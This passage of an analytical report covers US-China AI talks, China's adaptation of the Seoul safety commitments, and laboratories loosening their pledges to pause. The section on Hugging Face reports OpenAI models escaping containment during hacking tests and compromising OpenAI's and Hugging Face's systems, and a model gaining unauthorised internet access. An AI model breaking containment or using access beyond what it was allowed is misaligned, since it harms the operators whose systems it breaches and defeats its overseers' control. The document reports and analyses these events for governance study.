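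India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The American and Chinese leaders then discussed AI at their own meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain and the United States have renamed the institutes they created to test advanced models. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is a centre in the Commerce Department. South Korea and Japan have kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

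An international network links the institutes. A government can belong to it without testing anything, so a better sign that the network is working than attendance at scientific meetings, and the best one, would be several members testing the same model and publishing results that others can compare. In July 2026 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. Its contributors include staff of the British, Korean and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office, but it lists nobody as working for the American centre.

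The new names could mean that the two governments care less about severe risks, or that they now treat them as national security risks. American conduct in 2026 fits the second reading better. In June President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the government restricted two companies' models.

Describing AI safety in terms of national security still has drawbacks. Hacking and biological weapons fit easily into national security because governments already have enemies who might use them. A model that escapes its developer's control fits less well, and so do harms such as discrimination. Secrecy is the larger problem for spreading the norm abroad. Scientists who find a better safety test usually want others to copy it, but an intelligence agency may treat the same test as a secret to keep from rivals. Treating the norm as a security matter probably protected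 it in Washington but made it harder to share with Beijing.

### What China already required

In August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit, China's Interim Measures began requiring companies to register any generative model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the company has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025 breaks these requirements down into 31 categories of risk. Most of them concern what a model says or how it treats its users, rather than whether it could help a novice make a weapon.

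China's checks were compulsory and aimed mainly at content, while tests in the United States were aimed at severe risks and were officially voluntary for companies.

A national standards committee and China's computer emergency team released the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It covers severe risks, including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, loss of human control, and misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The September 2025 version added "prevent loss of control" as a principle. The framework is more explicit about this danger than most of the company frameworks that METR compared, but it is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

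China's leaders have also begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. A national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

### The Seoul promises in Chinese form

In 2004, the political scientist Amitav Acharya gave the name "localization" to the process in which local actors rework a foreign norm to fit their own institutions and beliefs. Krook and True also found that a norm's content changes as it spreads, but Acharya's concept is more specific about who changes it and why. Through localization, a country that declines the original text may still adopt much of what is in it.

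The Seoul commitments are a good example of a norm spreading to China, because the Chinese version appeared only seven months later and the steps in between are fairly clear. Chinese companies first encountered the norm when foreign organisers asked them to sign a text that others had written, and only Zhipu signed.

A Chinese sponsor with official standing then took up the norm. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. Sixteen of the seventeen had not signed at Seoul.

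The sponsors presented the text as a Chinese initiative. Singer explains that in China a policy idea needs traceable Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy, and that the government often launches a domestic project shortly before it joins an international one. The form was also familiar, because the same alliance had organised a pledge of industry self-discipline in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

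The drafters kept some promises, left out others and added a few. The table draws on Singer's comparison and on the clauses quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

| Promise | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models, including by red-teaming (trying to make them misbehave) | Yes | Yes, before release and throughout a model's life | Shared |
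| Be open about what models can and can't do | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Set up structures inside the company to keep models secure | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Support research on risks, and use AI on global problems | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | Yes | No | Missing |
| State what the company will do if a model crosses one | Yes, including not developing or releasing it | No | Missing |
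| Protect data and critical infrastructure | Less fully | In more detail | Expanded |
| Take safety measures suited to open-source projects | No specific clause | Yes | Added |

Some of the wording is identical, so Singer is confident that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. But the similarity doesn't show how much China took from Seoul, because Chinese law already required models to be assessed before release. The companies could have adopted the concern with severe risks from Seoul, but that is the weakest part of the Chinese text.

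Leaving out the thresholds could be called dilution, the loss of a norm's specific demands in order to win more supporters. Sixteen companies that hadn't signed in Seoul did sign the Chinese text. But drafters who only wanted to make signing easier would have had no reason to add a clause on open-source models, where Chinese companies are especially strong and might have preferred to be left alone. Singer suggests that the government wanted to show companies that it welcomed AI, after a harsh crackdown on technology firms during the pandemic, and that red lines would have looked too restrictive. On that explanation, the change was both adaptation and dilution, because the drafters fitted the norm to Chinese politics by cutting its most demanding part.

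Later Chinese texts have restored some of it. In July 2025 companies signed a revised version, including five that had not signed the first. It asks them to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", but the clause sets no limit. That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that is more demanding than the state-backed effort. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. This is close to an if-then commitment, but companies can choose whether to adopt it.

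Researchers are now trying to fit the norm into Chinese law. Chinese emergency law divides the response to a disaster into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, most of whose authors work at Chinese universities, argues that safety frameworks belong in the first two. A company would name in advance the abilities it will test for and the safeguards each would trigger, then run the tests at set intervals to give early warning. The paper recommends that regulators require both the tests and the frameworks. Its authors are advocates, so their claim that the frameworks fit neatly into Chinese law is partly meant to persuade. It may be an effective argument, because it asks Chinese officials to extend a system they already run instead of copying California.

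### Similar words and different practice

Zhipu signed both texts but had still not published a safety framework as of December 2025. Chinese companies also got some of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. This evidence suggests that Chinese companies have mostly not acted on their promises.

Published evidence may be an especially poor guide to how much safety testing companies do in China. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't released the results. Outsiders can't tell a company that runs serious tests in private from one that runs none. Critics can hold DeepSeek to the risk policy it published in December 2026, though a policy is not a substitute for test results.

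The Chinese commitments may also carry more force than their wording suggests. Nobody can be fined under the text, but a company that ignores a promise sponsored by its own ministry takes a risk that no Western company took at Seoul. If the pledge follows the path of the one in 2019 and 2020, its clauses could become regulation. The ministry's attention might therefore matter more than the strength of the wording. To test this, a researcher would need to know whether officials have ever asked a signatory for its test results.

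The closest Chinese equivalent to government testing of severe risks came from CAICT itself. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could get a model to produce complete attack code. American and British evaluators have much the same concern. This testing came closer to the Western norm than the companies' promises had, though it did not cover biological weapons.

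### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open government talks on AI. The talks planned for September would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

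Five days later Trump and Xi finished their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). That night the White House published a list of outcomes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the list included a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

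Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents call for an alert, or what the alert must contain. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. If it had broken into a Chinese company instead, the published terms would not make clear whether Washington had to tell Beijing. The White House says both sides will call AI "super intelligence". Most researchers use that term much more narrowly, so any later agreement will have to define the systems it covers.

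Even with clear terms, each government would have a reason to stay quiet about some incidents. If admitting an incident would do a government 20 units of harm, and being caught hiding it would do 100, the government should give the alert only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. The channel will therefore work best for incidents that the other side would probably notice anyway. Alerts about these incidents are still useful, because a prompt explanation could keep the other side from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack.

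*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent told an audience in New York he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. This is the nearest the two governments have come to the norm that they should test for severe risks. But Bessent was stating only one side's expectation, and the two countries can exchange practices without either adopting any.

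After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one place and only "major military actions" in another. The first version is much broader, since a drone that picks its own target might break it without breaking the second. President Biden and Xi had already agreed that a human should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so either version would widen an existing understanding. Promises like these are easy to make, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war, and neither has to let inspectors in.

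### How each side explains its position

Trump objects to cooperation mainly because he believes the United States is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that America was not going to put on the brakes. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that might hold the technology back.

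Bessent sounds more willing, but he too says that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. He thinks the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks is a lead for American laboratories. His position is compatible with Trump's if the United States shares warnings and general methods but accepts no limits, though a strict reading of Trump's remark would also rule out sharing methods.

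Xi has asked for more coordination. In Washington he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. Chinese officials describe the talks warmly but vaguely. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the September exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". A Fudan University commentary (2026) describes the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising.

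Others in China distrust American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators think Washington sought the talks because it fears losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July. A government that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, so American officials can discount Xi's appeals as critics discounted the laboratories' call for a slower pace. The Chinese commentators, who think America is losing, discount Washington's interest in talks for the same reason.

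### What helps agreement and what hinders it

The Singapore Consensus contains the best reply to Trump's argument. Bengio and colleagues hold that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", which benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage as long as it avoids sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed that scientists should study how much a model helps a would-be attacker, define clear red lines for loss of control, and set practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, which the Chinese companies' pledge leaves out.

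The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so no company or government promised anything by taking part. These texts are not all independent. CAICT, which announced the Chinese commitments, also sent contributors to Singapore, and Concordia AI helped write both the Shanghai framework and the Consensus. People like these can carry a norm across a border that their governments keep fairly closed, much as METR did between American laboratories. Because of this overlap, similar phrases in several documents may come from the same few people.

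How much a country gives up by sharing safety information depends on what it shares. A warning that a certain kind of safeguard fails could help both sides. Sharing a detailed test of hacking ability is riskier, since a developer could train a model to do well on it. The argument that sharing serves both sides is strongest for incident reports and general methods, and weakest for the tests that matter most to national security.

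Verification would be difficult even between friendly governments. Outsiders can't yet reliably check what American laboratories claim about their own models, and a Chinese inspector would get far less access than METR does. The Singapore Consensus's list of unfinished work includes secure access for independent examiners and tests that stay reliable even when a model can tell it is being tested. An agreement to test models before release would at first depend largely on each government's word.

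Open models remove part of this difficulty. Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so American evaluators can test them without permission. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with a model that an American company keeps on its own servers. But the American tests happen only after a model is released, and Bengio and colleagues note that its spread can't be reversed once the weights are public. They estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. A dangerous capability that American testers find in a closed model this year could appear in a model anyone can download by next year, which gives the US government a reason to want Chinese companies to test as well.

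Chip controls have the opposite effect. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Washington could in principle use the controls to spread the norm by coercion, offering chips in return for testing, but it has kept the two subjects separate, so China would gain no chips by testing more. Chinese commentators expect further limits only to speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, which would leave Washington with less to offer later.

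The dispute over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) does more direct damage. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

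Testing and distillation can look alike to a laboratory, because both involve asking a model many questions and keeping the answers. An American company that suspects theft will not want a Chinese institute to question its models this way, whatever the stated purpose. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see more room for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and crisis management. The two governments could begin in those areas, each testing its own country's models by an agreed method and reporting only whether a model passed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

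## Recognising and answering a retreat

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop developing any model that it couldn't make acceptably safe. It announced the change, explained it at length and took on new duties to report on risk. Readers disagreed over whether this was an honest revision or a broken promise.

Laboratories have good reason to revise their safety policies, since they wrote the first ones before anyone knew what later models could do. But a company that only wants to escape an inconvenient promise will also call the change a revision, so outsiders need a way to tell a justified change from a retreat.

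### Five questions about a changed promise

1. What exactly did the company promise, including any exceptions? People often remember a promise as firmer than its text.
2. What replaced it? A different safeguard against the same danger suggests revision. A looser duty, or none at all, suggests erosion.
3. Did the company announce the change and give reasons that others can check? A quiet deletion suggests that it expected criticism and had no good answer.
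4. Was the promise about to bind? Dropping a promise just before it would cost something is suspicious, although that may also be when its flaws become clear.
5. How did others react? If rivals and the public object, the norm may survive one company's departure. If rivals copy the change and nobody complains, the norm is weakening.

It also matters whether the company disputes the norm's application or its validity, a distinction that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann develop in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020). Disputes over validity, rather than application, tend to weaken a norm.

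AI companies can blur this distinction by accepting a norm in principle and attaching conditions that are rarely met. They then dispute only how the norm applies, but the effect is close to rejecting it.

### Drift that nobody decides on

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because the cold might stop the boosters' seals from working. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The seals had eroded on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, so managers had gradually come to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. By the night of the launch decision, anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was dangerous.

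*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies Vaughan's idea to laboratories. It argues that they work under similar conditions: intense competition, reassurance from past releases that went well, warnings that don't reach the people who decide, and outside checks that depend on the company's cooperation. The paper describes its main contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical", so it gives a reason to look for drift at laboratories but doesn't prove that drift is happening.

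The paper also concedes that a company learning from experience would revise its policies too. It suggests a partial way to tell learning from normalization. Revisions that come from learning should follow new safety information, while those that come from normalization should follow competitive events, loosen procedures and entrench the exceptions for competition.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's list of updates make a rough version of this test possible:

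| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| October 2024 | The company must argue that a model is well short of a danger threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance | Stricter in principle, harder to check |
| October 2024 | A broader exception for careless rivals | Looser |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Stricter |
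| March 2025 | No more duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No more pledge to pause | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular reports on overall risk | Stricter |
| April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews | Stricter |

Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of the changes that loosened its standards. In 2024, for example, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between tests because short deadlines led to rushed work. That reason is sensible, but drift could look the same from inside a company that misses a standard, sees no harm result and then relaxes the standard.

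The exception for rivals fits the normalization pattern best. Williams and Freund trace its history. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 rivals' conduct became the main condition for pausing at all.

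But a test that counts every response to competition as a bad sign will fail responses that are right. Anthropic's case also differs from *Challenger* in that NASA's managers didn't notice that their standards had shifted, whereas Anthropic published an explanation of its largest change.

### The old and new policies compared

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
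|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a model capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards, subject to the exception for rivals | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals can show strong safety |
| Security | Existing protections now, with a stricter level required for more capable models | Existing protections stay, but the stricter level is only a recommendation to the whole industry |
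| AI that automates research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | The written case is a recommendation, and applies once a model can double the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and on the safeguards for it | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
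| Outside review | Some input from outside experts | Compulsory only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has cut important evidence from the public report |

Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The stricter security level, which RAND calls SL4, would protect a model from theft by state-level attackers.

The new conditions for pausing leave a gap. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, and must match its rivals' precautions if all of them can show they have contained the risk. If the race is close and even one rival cannot show this, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Leading laboratories have been in roughly that position for years. A third condition calls for Anthropic to copy a rival's better safeguard when it can do so at similar or lower cost, but doesn't require a delay.

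Under the new policy, if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival and goes ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must say so in its risk report, compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. Its board and its trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause would.

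### Anthropic's reasons and the timing

Anthropic withdrew the promise partly because the thresholds were ambiguous, but mainly because of competition. It argues in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast, before keeping the promise had done any harm.

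Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. However, Anthropic could have dealt with this problem by giving the decision to an outside body.

The timing is partly suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the threshold of being able to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. But crossing it would have required a written case about the risks, not a pause, and Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model that covered some of what the written case would have.

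An earlier change left less time before the standard took effect. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and began applying it eight days later. It argued that the main biological danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which didn't depend on employees stealing the model. That may be correct, but outsiders had almost no time to examine the argument before the weaker standard applied.

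Anthropic says that it restructured the policy in 2026 "before we reach these higher levels". Changing a promise early is better than changing it at the last moment because critics have time to object, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise.

### Was the promise broken?

Williams and Freund, who wrote for GovAI but gave their own views, at first disliked the new policy and then became more positive. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and reported more, which was the option they preferred. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so they considered the loss of the pledge smaller than other critics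 did.

They also complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that it could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for safety goals, and that if competition is the problem, it should have been pushing harder for regulation.

The case that Anthropic broke a promise rests on how it had presented the pledge. It had called the policy a "public commitment", and it did not correct the many people who understood the pause as binding. Some may have taken jobs at the company or defended voluntary rules because of that belief. A pledge to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, so withdrawing it beforehand can leave the public no better protected than breaking it would. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Stuart Russell says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably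 unsafe to do so". This is harsher than Anthropic's text, which does not commit the company to a risky release but does allow one, with a promise to justify it.

Anthropic can reply that the policy always allowed revision and contained an exception, and that no one has identified a time when the old text required a pause and the company continued anyway. On that evidence, it is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause than that it broke it. Judged by the five questions, version 3.0 clearly erodes the pausing norm, though Anthropic announced the change openly and made a real improvement in reporting. Better reporting doesn't replace the commitment to pause, because reporting on a dangerous model doesn't contain it.

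### OpenAI's clause and Google's weapons pledge

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is a dispute about how to apply the norm. The conditions are fairly specific, but OpenAI alone would decide whether it had met them.

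Google came closer to rejecting a norm when it revised its AI principles in February 2025. In 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google had listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The new principles replaced this list with promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which are much harder to test against a particular contract. The announcement stressed global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI, but gave no specific reason for dropping the list.

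Google made its change after OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024 and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. The Future of Life Institute describes a gradual reversal across the industry between 2024 and 2026. Rivals that had already made the same change were unlikely to criticise Google for it.

### Did one retreat cause another?

The institute's Summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Readers can discount the reviewers' language for that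 reason, but the companies' own documents show the changes.

It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic led and the others followed, especially since Williams and Freund had warned that rivals might use version 3.0 as an excuse. The dates rule this out for two of the three:

- October 2024: Anthropic broadens its exception for rivals.
- February 2025: Google DeepMind says that its use of its own safety measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
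- April 2025: OpenAI adds its clause on rivals' releases.
- February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause.

Anthropic's 2026 policy can't have caused changes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a year earlier. Anthropic's 2024 exception could have influenced them, or all three companies could have responded separately to stronger competition. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, promised to stop developing a model that reached the framework's highest risk level, so Meta must have weakened that pledge later and could have followed any of the other three companies.

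The order of events therefore fits only loosely with the unravelling of Granovetter's ten laboratories, in which each departure triggers the next. To confirm that pattern, researchers would need evidence that one company cited another's change when making its own. All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain a similar promise, and none has publicly withdrawn from them.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

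The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped containment during internal tests of their hacking ability. They had compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure the full risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

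Leaders of other AI companies pressed OpenAI to explain the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August.

Some experts also thought the models in the incident might already have been at the "Critical" level of risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the framework's promise that at this level OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

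On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different and still unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, as did some work on Astra that met new security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

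On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether the duty began when the company suspected that the model had reached the threshold or when it confirmed this, and on how much work counts as "further development". The promise leaves both points open. A strict reader would say that OpenAI slowed down but did not halt.

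The second pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, after barring internet access during training.

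### A restored norm or brief caution?

Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the explanations people feel they have to give. By that measure, the norm of pausing was stronger in August than the revised policies suggest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman justifying OpenAI's pause by what the company had "always said" it would do if models outpaced safety work. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic would hardly have needed to argue this if it thought nobody expected it to pause.

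OpenAI reported that its pauses also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it stopped again within weeks when another problem appeared. Some of the changes should outlast the scare. A central system can now cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began working inside the company in November.

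There are good reasons for doubt, though. Both pauses followed failures that OpenAI had to fix anyway, and the longer one lasted two weeks. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. He also said that how long the caution lasts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment. While it was pausing, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework containing its promise to halt. Under the fourth question, a rewrite deserves close reading when it begins just as a promise starts to constrain the company that made it.

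OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, gives some idea of the replacement. It says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That could be stricter than the old promise, because it would apply to every such run, not only after a model reaches the highest level of risk. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and falling short of an aspiration is less embarrassing than breaking a promise to halt.

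The later talk of slowing down concerns a different norm. In 2023 Anthropic in effect said that it would stop if its own model was unsafe, whatever others did. By late 2026 the leaders of four laboratories had endorsed pacing development together. OpenAI's policy paper defines pacing as collective action by laboratories combined with government measures to change their incentives. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These proposals are more ambitious than a single company's pause, but they allow each laboratory to wait for the others without breaking its word.

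The shock therefore seems to have restored, at one company, the practice of pausing after a serious failure, but not the old promise to pause before one. A better sign of recovery would be a laboratory delaying a model solely because of a test result, with no incident in the news and a rival about to release its own model.

### What others can do about a retreat

Outsiders can publicly compare a company's old promise with its new one and with those of other companies. This takes little effort and has produced small results. After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That clarified the policy but did not restore the pledge. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that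 more companies answer it now than at first. Tegmark is not a neutral source, and the rankings are mixed evidence, since Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

One later change matches a recommendation in the index. In July the institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely, and by November OpenAI required a review before wide internal use. The Hugging Face incident is a much more likely cause of the change, but the published recommendation gave OpenAI a specific reform to adopt once it wanted one.

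Rivals can answer a retreat by each promising to take a precaution if the others do. This worked quickly for embedded evaluators. OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer within hours, and its first assessors had started by mid-November. The measure took fairly few resources, and each company could see whether the other had done it.

Matching promises to pause are much harder. Anthropic's policy calls for strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. With five such competitors and an independent 90 percent chance of getting that evidence about each, Anthropic would have only a 59 percent chance of getting it about all five. Two companies can also each promise to be careful if the other is, and both keep that promise while neither is careful. One of them has to go first, or an outsider they both trust has to confirm that they are acting together.

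Buyers can write an AI supplier's safety policy into a contract, so that the supplier loses the sale if it weakens the policy. The best evidence for this approach comes from the garment industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Over 200 clothing brands then signed a legally binding accord to pay for factory inspections and stop buying from suppliers that refused to make repairs. Within five years, factories had fixed most of the hazards the inspectors found. These duties outlasted the initial shock because suppliers depended on the brands for their income.

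AI companies' largest customers could have similar influence, but they don't all want more caution. Military demand has helped move laboratories away from their old bans on military work, and the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic was about limits the company wanted to keep. Hospitals, banks and civilian agencies would be more promising. They could ask for notice before a supplier loosens its framework and for the right to cancel the contract if it does.

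Law is the most reliable way to preserve a promise, but so far it mainly protects the duty to publish. In May OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps the practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, so it can relax them without changing the text that regulators enforce.

California's 30-day deadline for explaining a changed framework can fall after the change has taken effect, so legislators could require notice beforehand instead. The mine ban treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, which kept five countries bound while the other members argued with them, though all five still left.
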